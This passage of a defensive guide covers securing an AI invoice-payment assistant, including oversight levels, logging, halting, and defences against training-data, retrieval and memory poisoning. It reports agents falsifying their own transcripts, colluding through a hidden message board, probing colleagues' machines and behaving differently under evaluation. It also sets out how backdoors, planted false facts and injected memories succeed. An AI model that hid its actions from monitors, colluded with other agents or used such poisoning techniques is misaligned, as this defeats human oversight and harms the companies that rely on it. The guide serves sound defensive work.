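The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. The company already has a list of actions from its map of the system, and can place each one at one of four levels:

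- Automatic: the assistant acts alone, and people consult the record only if something goes wrong.
- Logged: the assistant acts alone, and a person reviews the records afterwards.
- Approved: the software holds the action until a person has accepted it.
- Forbidden: the software refuses the action, whoever asks for it.

| Action | Worst likely result | Can the company undo it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
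| Read a new invoice | False information misleads the assistant | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Look up the terms of a supplier with an invoice that week | The assistant compares the invoice with the wrong terms | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Add a comment to the supplier notes | A clerk believes a false comment | Yes, except for decisions already based on it | Logged |
| Prepare a payment to a verified supplier, within the limits | A wrong draft awaits release | Yes, until someone releases it | Logged |
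| Send a prepared payment to the bank | Money goes to the wrong company | Often not | Approved |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Future payments go to a thief | The details, but perhaps not the payments | Forbidden |
| Delete emails or log records | Nobody can work out what happened | No | Forbidden |

The assistant has no permission to release payments, so a clerk gives the approval in the fifth row by releasing the payment. The agencies would allow log records to be deleted once a person had reviewed the request, but this assistant never needs to delete any, and banning deletion outright is simpler.

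An action can become harder to reverse with time. An error in a draft payment is easy to fix before the bank sends the money, but afterwards the money may be unrecoverable. Actions that are harmless one at a time can also add up. One false comment in the notes is easy to correct, but if the assistant writes 500 comments with the same mistake, somebody has to find them all. The company should therefore rank an action by what happens if the assistant repeats it many times before anyone notices.

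The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions while people handle only the riskiest. This saves time, but agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, and in the Hugging Face case agents that were supposed to be isolated cooperated. The company would be better off using ordinary software for any check it can write as a rule, such as whether the payment exceeds the invoice.

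### How much a person can approve

Requiring approval for every action isn't practical, even if it looks safest. Suppose the company's agents take 400 actions a day, and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take more than 13 hours a day. A clerk with only an hour for the job would have nine seconds per action, which is too short to open the contract before approving it. Checking only the riskiest 5%, or 20 actions, would take 40 minutes.

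With this method, the clerk can stop a harmful action only if the ranking puts it among the 20. To find mistakes that the ranking misses, the clerk could also check ten of the other 380 actions each day, chosen at random, which would take another 20 minutes. A particular mistake among the 380 has only a one in 38 chance of being checked that day. But if the assistant makes the same kind of mistake once a day, the clerk has an even chance of seeing it within about 26 working days. Random checks can therefore find persistent faults, but they would rarely catch a single fraudulent payment.

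Both the CaMeL paper and Meta's Rule of Two warn about approval fatigue, the tendency to accept requests without reading them after seeing too many. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners repeatedly recommend human approval, but their guidance gives no figures for how often reviewers approve a bad action, so the company should measure this itself. Its security staff could occasionally add deliberately wrong drafts to the queue, with the accounting system set to block their release, and count how many the clerks catch. A small sample can mislead, because catching all 20 planted drafts would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

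On the approval screen, the accounting system should display the invoice itself, the contract terms and the verified account number, and highlight any differences. A clerk who sees only the assistant's summary, "invoice matches contract", is relying on the assistant's check. The screen could also show whether this supplier's invoices usually come to a similar amount.

### What reviewers miss

The malicious code in the AISI case failed because a maintainer reviewed and rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI considers this a narrow escape, because in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer was also more likely to notice a problem than a clerk with 400 drafts to approve, because the code was a single proposed change from an unfamiliar contributor.

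Reviewers can also miss things because the record is wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained successful falsifications. These were all small, but even an attentive reviewer who read only those transcripts would have had a false account of some actions.

Automated reviewers aren't subject to fatigue, but they also miss things. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases from its own internal use in which a model had taken unwanted actions, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged all the missed cases to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource it had been using was missing, explored other running machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged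 to other employees. An accounts department might consider it more serious if its assistant searched through colleagues' files. The test was also small and used behaviour that OpenAI already knew about, so it provides little evidence of how well the monitoring would catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

### Giving the agent more freedom

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. A company needs to set a numerical threshold for granting more autonomy, or the assistant will get more freedom whenever the clerks are busy.

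Suppose the company wants to let the accounting system release small payments to long-standing suppliers without a clerk, and the clerks have checked $n$ of the assistant's drafts without finding an error. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

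$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean drafts, the error rate could still be about 1%. At 20 drafts a day, the company would get there in three weeks. Lowering the possible error rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean drafts, or about 30 weeks. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the size of the payments. It might be for payments under €100, because the expected loss would be at most €1 per payment and two minutes of a clerk's time could cost about as much.

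The assistant's clean record is evidence only about the conditions it worked in, so if nobody attacked the mailbox during those three weeks, the record doesn't show how the assistant would handle an attack. A thief who learns that the company releases small payments automatically can also send small invoices. The company therefore has to keep the weekly and per-supplier limits after it stops requiring the clerk's approval.

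The evidence also goes out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. When the company changes the model, the system prompt or a tool, it should move automatic payments back to "approved" until the new version has its own record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to withdraw autonomy as well as when to extend it. They also caution that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which is a reason to give more weight to drafts from ordinary working weeks than to results from a special trial.

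### Keeping records the agent can't change

When a supplier complains about a wrong payment, the company must be able to reconstruct how it happened. For each payment, the log should contain the clerk's request, the email and contract the assistant read, any notes it used, the exact tool call and its result. It should also record the versions of the model, system prompt and tools, the credential used, and who released the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and logging any change to its identity or privileges.

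The agencies advise isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. The software that executes each tool call should therefore write the log and send it to a system the assistant can't access with its credential. The accounting system should keep its own record of every draft it receives. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Here, the company can just compare the two records each night. If a draft appears in only one, something has failed or someone has interfered.

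Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The company should keep this text because it can help an investigator, but shouldn't treat it as proof of why the assistant acted. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

Detailed logs are only useful if someone or something reads them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI staff, agents had been leaving each other notes for months before the Hugging Face attack, on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI says it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

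OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, which now uses about 20% extra computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that examine the model's activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards. A company that rents its model usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it has complete records of its own tool calls. For an assistant with four tools, those records are much easier to check.

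### Triggers that cut permissions

An agent can act faster than people can read its logs, so some responses have to be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as unexpected behaviour appears. For the invoice assistant, they could look like this:

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| A draft names a supplier with no invoice that week | Refuse the draft and alert the clerk |
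| The assistant attempts a forbidden action | Suspend its payment tool until someone has investigated |
| It prepares more than twice the usual number of payments in an hour | Suspend the payment tool and hold that hour's drafts |
| The log and the accounting system's record disagree | Revoke its credential |
| The log stops receiving entries | Block every tool that changes anything |

Some of these alarms will be false. The number of payments might double at the end of a quarter, for example. The milder responses therefore suspend only the payment tool, so the assistant can keep comparing invoices with contracts while someone investigates. The agencies call this graceful degradation. They also recommend first reviewing cases where a guardrail was triggered or a person refused an action, since these are the most likely signs of a larger problem.

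The triggers should cover unusual results as well as known kinds of attack. AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise. Such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and AISI is now adding some.

### Stopping the agent

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that system, which connects all the work that models do on the company's research infrastructure. If the system fails, model output stops too. A company that uses OpenAI's models in its software still has to build its own way to halt an agent.

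The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. OpenAI's target for detection is an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security. An agent that made one payment every ten seconds could make 180 in those 30 minutes, and only three or four more in the 35 seconds. Detection also took longer than shutdown in the AISI case. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, the alert came on the morning of 28 July, and AISI had terminated every run within an hour of the alert. Most companies would gain more from faster detection, or from a delay before payments become final, than from a faster off switch.

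Halting the model also doesn't cancel what it has already set in motion. If the accounting system releases approved payments at 5 p.m., they will go out at 5 p.m. even if someone switched the assistant off at noon. The company should therefore halt the assistant in this order:

1. Revoke its credential in the accounting system, so that no further tool call works, whatever the model does.
2. Hold every payment it has prepared that hasn't reached the bank.
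3. Stop the software that runs the assistant, and any other agent that relies on its output.
4. Copy the logs, the context window and the notes before anyone restarts or cleans up anything.

The first step doesn't depend on the assistant's cooperation, because a message telling it to stop would be just more text in its context window, which the assistant might not follow.

The company has to rehearse stopping the assistant, because permissions and software change. Every few months, it could run a drill in which the assistant repeatedly pays a test supplier and a clerk who doesn't know the time in advance has to notice the payments and stop the assistant. The company should measure the time from the first wrong payment to the last one that took effect. It might also discover that only one person can revoke the assistant's credential and that this person is away.

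### Recovery and ownership

After a halt, the company has to repair what the assistant changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return it to known good behaviour. For the assistant, this means saving the system prompt, tools, policies and model version together. Restoring an earlier version doesn't restore the records, so the company also needs dated copies of the supplier notes and contracts, and has to check every payment that relied on a bad entry. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, so the clerks should stay able to process invoices by hand.

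The assistant should then get a new credential, in case someone copied the old one, and restart at a lower level of autonomy.

Repairing the damage may involve outsiders. AISI worked with GitHub, the site where its agent had acted, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with. AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. The company would have to warn suppliers and its bank, then search its own logs for the same pattern, because the fraudulent account number a clerk happened to notice may not have been the first.

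The agencies advise organisations to set out in policy who is legally accountable for their agents and who owns the risk, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. The company should name one person as the assistant's owner, probably the head of accounts, with a deputy for absences. The owner decides the level of each action, signs off any increase in autonomy and sets a date for reviewing it. The developers can advise, but they don't bear the cost of a wrong payment and may be keen to see the assistant do more.

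The owner and deputy must be able to halt the assistant without asking permission, and nobody should blame them if the alarm is false. At least one of them has to be reachable whenever the assistant is running. The company can make this easy by scheduling the weekly payment run for a weekday morning, when the bank is also open and can still stop a transfer.

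## Protecting the data a model is trained on

The limits on the invoice assistant's payments hold whatever its model proposes. Within those limits, the company relies on the model's judgement, which comes from its training data. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A company can also fine-tune a model itself. Suppose this one trains a small open-weight model on 5,000 past invoices, each with a clerk's decision to pay or hold. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing the pretraining, and anyone who can change the company's files can influence the fine-tuning.

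### General damage and backdoors

Corrupted training data can make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If a share $\epsilon$ of the training text is corrupt, the relative increase in perplexity is roughly

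$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Because this damage depends on the share of corrupt text, a developer can reduce it by adding clean text. Ordinary tests also have a fair chance of revealing it, since it affects ordinary work.

A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A backdoored invoice model might correctly hold every overpriced invoice except those with a certain phrase in the footer. The company could test it on thousands of past invoices and find nothing wrong, because none contains the phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) explains that some backdoors respond to a topic or a type of situation instead of a fixed phrase.

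### How few documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more clean text for larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained 72 models in all, including three runs of each combination. The attack aimed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

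Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data worked at all four model sizes, but 100 were not enough. An attack counted as successful if it raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 at every size. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes it possible to compare the old assumption with the result:

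| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned documents needed, if 0.1% were the threshold | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Poisoned documents that worked | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the training text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

Because the attack takes a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage of the training data, larger models are no safer and adding clean text doesn't help. The developer has to keep the poisoned documents out. If an attacker gets 1,000 of them into the collection, a filter that catches half leaves 500, twice as many as this attack needed. To get down to 100, the filter would have to catch 90%. Wrongly discarding a harmless web page does less harm than blocking a supplier's genuine invoice, because the developer has plenty of other pages to use.

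The result may not extend to the attacks that matter most. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which would be of little use to a thief, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't put the pretrained models through the later training that turns them into assistants. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

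### Do backdoors survive later training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor was supposed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

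The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name in the user's own request, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters in outside text, the figures were 10.5% and 2.1%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, so a buyer could not have detected the poisoning by comparing these scores.

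The 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 short documents, so this does not replicate the 250-document result. With only 2,500, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, and that figure comes from a single training run. Training a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to require many more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish, at least if the behaviour has to survive later training. The studies are also not fully independent, because the two teams share two members.

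Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference, with no trigger, for one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Later training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a fixed response to a trigger. Nobody has published a comparable test on models the size of today's leading ones, and these results don't agree well enough to predict the outcome.

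### Fine-tuning

Most companies will never pretrain a model, but many fine-tune one on data they choose. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations often collect this data from crowdworkers or open-source communities and find it hard to vet.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

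Extra clean data can even make the poison harder to find. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 50 poisoned records and a clerk checks 300 records at random. In a set of 1,000, the clerk will almost certainly see at least one of the 50. In a set of 100,000, the chance is only

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{300} \approx 14\%$$

and the clerk still has to recognise the record as false.

### A procedure for keeping data intact

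NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is an information sheet that the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For the company's 5,000 invoices, its main steps would look like this:

1. Choose reliable sources. The developers take the invoices and decisions directly from the accounting system, not from copies in employees' folders.
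2. Check the data before storing it. They look for false or malicious records and leave out anything suspicious.
3. Record the data's provenance. A signed ledger lists where each record came from and every later change. People can add entries but can't edit or remove old ones.
4. Hash the data. A changed hash reveals that somebody, or a faulty disk, has altered a record.
5. Sign the original set and every revision. Whoever makes a change signs it, so the company knows whom to ask about it.
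6. Restrict access. The developers classify the data by sensitivity, encrypt it, and let only a few named people change it.
7. Check again just before training. If the check fails, they stop the training and audit the whole database.
8. Require certification from suppliers. Anyone who provides data or a model states formally that it is free from known compromised data.

The sheet also covers data drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs after deployment.

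The agencies' recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples now looks doubtful, because Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to a backdoor. Extra clean data should still help against general damage.

Public datasets need an additional check. Many are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents later. Somebody who buys an expired address can replace what used to be there, and the agencies say that buying enough addresses to poison some datasets has cost as little as $60. They recommend that the dataset's maker publish a hash of each item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. This doesn't work for freshly crawled pages, which have no trusted original to compare with. For these, the agencies suggest relying only on information that appears on many separate websites.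 If an organisation can't check web-crawled data properly, they advise against using it.

### One check that fails and one that passes

Record 2,417 in the company's training set is an invoice for €4,200 under a contract capped at €4,000. The clerk marked it "hold". When the set is complete, the software calculates its hash, which begins with a41f. The head of accounts signs this hash with a secret key, and the training software has the matching public key.

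A week later, an intruder changes "hold" to "pay". Before training, the software recalculates the hash, which now begins with 07c9. The signature no longer matches, so training doesn't start. Replacing the stored hash wouldn't help the intruder, who can't sign the new one without the secret key. If the company has also stored a hash for each record, it can immediately identify record 2,417 as the altered one and restore it from a backup.

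Record 3,108 was false from the start. In February, a thief posing as a supplier sent an invoice with a new account number, and a clerk paid it. Nobody had discovered the fraud when the developers assembled the set, so the recorded decision is "pay". The head of accounts signs this record with all the others, and it passes every later check. The model then trains on an example in which a changed account number was acceptable.

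The signature proves that the head of accounts approved the data and that nobody has changed it since. To find out whether the data is true, the company has to compare it with another source, such as the verified supplier record, before signing. That comparison would have revealed the wrong account number.

When the real supplier complains in May, the company can use the provenance ledger to look up which training sets contain record 3,108 and which models it trained on them. Deleting the record won't change a model that has already been trained on it, so the company has to correct the sets, sign the new versions and retrain the models.

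### What cleaning and detection can find

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The size of this advantage depends on how well the defender inspects them.

Ordinary data cleaning removes a lot of poisoned text, mostly by accident. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages, then applied the filters that developers use to remove pages of poor quality or in the wrong language. Of the pages where the planted text reached the filters, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so the filters were evidently discarding most of these pages whether or not they were poisoned. They estimate that about 0.13% of all pages would carry a planted comment into the training data, so an attacker who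 wanted 250 of them would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. This makes an attack more laborious, but an attacker could still do it with automated posting.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but left about two thirds of planted false claims in place.

Anomaly detection looks for training examples that differ statistically from the rest. *GradSentry* (2026) calculates how each fine-tuning example would change the model's parameters. The changes from poisoned examples tend to spread over more directions than those from clean ones, so the software can filter them out. The company could try this on its invoice set, but a buyer who receives only a finished model has no examples to test.

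*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that checks finished models for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing some of the data that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, collects the fragments that keep recurring, and adds each one to ordinary prompts. A fragment is suspicious if it makes the model's output much more predictable, changes that output sharply, and has little connection with the rest of the prompt in the model's attention mechanism. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because an approximate version is often enough to activate the backdoor.

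Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and that it is not a "silver bullet". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's basic idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test didn't use the full scanner, but it suggests that backdoors tied to a topic or style are much harder to find than those tied to fixed phrases.

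*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on about 800 backdoored models. The best simple method tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. This overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a real defender wouldn't know to put the trigger on the list. On some models, ranking first was also weak evidence that a token was the trigger. On one, 97% of the random tokens also produced the harmful behaviour. More sophisticated searches never found the trigger.

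The poisoned models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average, although scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. A company should therefore reject a model that fails a scan, but keep all its other controls in place when a model passes.

### What the buyer of a finished model can check

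A developer can sign a model in the same way as a dataset, by hashing the files that contain its parameters and settings and signing the hashes. A buyer who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. The key should come from the developer's own website, because anyone who tampered with the download page could have replaced a key published there. A valid signature proves that these are the files the developer released, but a model that already had a backdoor when the developer signed it would also pass the check.

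If the company rents a model over the internet, it never receives the files and can't check even this much.

| Question | Downloaded model | Rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the version the developer released? | Check the signature | Ask for a fixed version and notice of any change |
| Can the files run malicious code? | Scan them for malware before loading them | The provider has to check |
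| Does the model have a backdoor? | Run a scanner and test its behaviour; neither can rule one out | Test its behaviour, which can't rule one out |
| What was in the training data? | Ask the developer for a signed statement and evidence | The same |

For the last question, *AI Data Security* says developers should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A developer who had never checked the data could honestly certify this, so the buyer should also ask how the developer filtered the data and what share of deliberately planted poisoned data the filters caught in tests. The paper says developers should ideally provide such test results.

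If the company fine-tunes the model, it is the last party to change it, so it should sign the result and record which base model and which version of the invoice set it used. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether a model in use was trained on record 3,108.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, since nobody can guarantee clean training data. The rule that payments may go only to verified accounts stops a backdoored model from sending money to a thief's account, but a backdoor could still make the model approve inflated invoices from a real supplier. Ordinary software should therefore compare each invoiced amount with the contract, without relying on the model's decision.

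## Protecting the documents, records and memory a running system uses

Comparing each invoice with its contract helps only if the software has the right contract. Even a model with clean training data will approve a wrong payment if somebody has raised the price limit in the contract store, or if the store still holds last year's version. A change to a stored document takes effect the next time the system looks the document up, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model.

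### From the contract to the answer

Suppose a supplier's contract limits each invoice to €4,000, and an amendment raises the limit to €4,500 from 1 July. The legal department files both documents in its contract system. A program copies them to the assistant's document store and splits them into passages of a few hundred words. An encoder turns each passage into an embedding, which in this example is a single list of numbers, and the software saves the embeddings in an index.

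When a clerk asks about the limit, the software encodes the question too and gives every passage a score. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of passage $T_i$ for question $Q$ as

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The software puts the passages with the highest scores, often the top five, in the context window, and the model answers from them. The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true, up to date, or something this clerk may read.

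| Stage | Alteration | Staleness | Wrong reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone with editing rights changes the limit | Nobody files the amendment | The folder is open to the whole company |
| Copying | An intruder adds a file straight to the store | The program misses the amendment | The copy loses the original's access list |
| Splitting | A limit loses the sentence saying when it applies | Old passages stay beside the new ones | A passage from a restricted annex gets the main contract's label |
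| Indexing | Someone replaces a passage or its label | Deleted contracts stay searchable | One index serves every department |
| Retrieval | Planted passages crowd out the true one | The old limit scores as well as the new one | The search uses the assistant's access rights instead of the clerk's |
| Answer | The model misreads a passage | A saved answer outlives the contract | The answer ends up in a shared note |

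The most likely failure in this example can happen without an attacker. The contract and the amendment use almost the same words, so both score highly and the model may answer €4,000, the old limit. The company should remove superseded passages from the index. For exact facts such as price limits, it would be better to have ordinary software look up the current value by contract number and use similarity search only for questions that need a passage of text.

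### Planting a false fact

An attacker could plant a document that tells the assistant to ignore the limit, or one that gives a false limit of €9,000. The false limit, like a false account number on an invoice, contains no instruction for an injection filter to find. Zou and colleagues point out that detectors had already caught injected instructions reliably and with few false alarms, which made attacks that use instructions less stealthy than attacks that use false facts.

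In one experiment, attackers planted five false texts for each question they targeted, in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system gave the attackers' answer to 97% of those questions, although the attackers could neither see the store nor query the model. A planted text must score highly enough for the software to retrieve it, and then lead the model to give the attackers' answer. A large store offers little protection, since the planted text has to outrank only the few passages that deal with the same question.

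Many systems now add a reranker, a slower model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and picks the best few. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker on only ordinary documents, and it still halved the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack. They then built an attack aimed at rerankers. The table gives attack success rates for 500 general-knowledge questions, with five planted documents per question. The RobustRAG defence has the model answer from each document separately and combines the answers. TrustRAG, another defence, removes groups of suspiciously similar documents and compares the rest with information the model learned in training.

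| Defence | PoisonedRAG | 2026 attack | Minutes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 82.2% | Not reported |
| Reranker | 34.8% | 72.2% | 3.4 |
| Reranker and RobustRAG | 28.8% | 69.2% | 25.3 |
| Reranker and TrustRAG | 21.8% | 48.0% | 16.8 |

The 2026 attack used the reranker's parameters, which are often public, but a simpler version without them still succeeded against the reranker 63.0% of the time. Attackers also need fewer documents than before. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question, and the 2026 attack got past the reranker on 58.6% of questions with one document.

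Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a stronger defence against planted documents in *ShieldRAG*. The software first discards documents that share suspiciously few or suspiciously many words with the question. The model answers from each remaining document separately, and the software searches again for evidence on each candidate answer, leaving out the documents that produced it. Finally, the model weighs the new evidence against its own knowledge. With five planted documents of mixed types, attacks on one set of 100 questions succeeded 64% of the time without a defence, 13% with TrustRAG and 5% with ShieldRAG. On a harder set, an attacker who knew the filter's thresholds and could make ten rewrites per question raised the success rate against ShieldRAG from 20% to 27%.

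These results probably overstate how well ShieldRAG would work on company documents. The model in the 64% test could answer 81% of the questions correctly without any documents, and attack success rose from 5% to 14% when Wei and colleagues removed the step that uses what the model learned in training. No model will have learned in training what this company agreed with its paper supplier. There may also be only one genuine document about the agreement, so a search for further evidence could find only more planted text.

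Tests of defences against planted texts can be too easy. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations. In at least eight, the planted texts contained the target question word for word, which real attackers could avoid. When they deleted the question from the texts used in the PoisonedRAG attack, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would use. A buyer should ask whether the planted texts contained the question and what the false-alarm rate was before relying on a low figure, such as the average attack success of 0.8% to 8.0% that *GuardRAG* (2026) reports on three sets of questions.

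*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found 13 attacks much less effective on expanded versions of the usual question sets, but none of the seven defences it tested gave robust protection. The company can protect itself better by controlling who adds documents to the store, since all these attacks depend on getting a document into it.

### Notes that later sessions trust

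An agent's memory is a document store that the agent writes itself. Chu's survey of work up to April 2026 found no benchmark for attacks that last across sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) have since built one, described in *MemoryDojo*. In one of their examples, an email falsely claims that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this claim might leak every later invoice.

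In each test, an agent worked through a series of tasks in separate sessions. The attacker planted text in a single tool result in the first session and did nothing after that. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems. The researchers had tuned the planted text to each system. The last column comes from longer runs that had more varied tasks and started with about 48 harmless conversations in memory.

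| Memory system | Runs that stored the planted text | Later tasks that followed it | Runs that followed it at least once | The same, with a well-filled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

Graphiti stored the planted text every time but seldom retrieved it, so the choice of memory system matters even when every system accepts the same text. A fuller memory helped because the planted text had to compete with more entries for retrieval. With a fuller memory, the agent using Memora followed the planted text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but this still affected nearly half of the runs, and a single wrong payment may be enough for a thief.

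The planted text also spread. When an agent acted on a bad note, the memory system could record that session, producing a second note with the same content. Depending on the system, these copies appeared in 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any planted text, so deleting the original note would often leave a copy behind.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied false memories about the user that lie dormant until a relevant request. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the planted preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. The memory software later retrieved at least 90% of the false memories for related requests but at most 18% for unrelated ones, so testing an assistant on a few random tasks could easily miss a false memory about, for example, one supplier. In related tasks where an agent could take actions,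 the models acted on a retrieved false memory 60% to 89% of the time.

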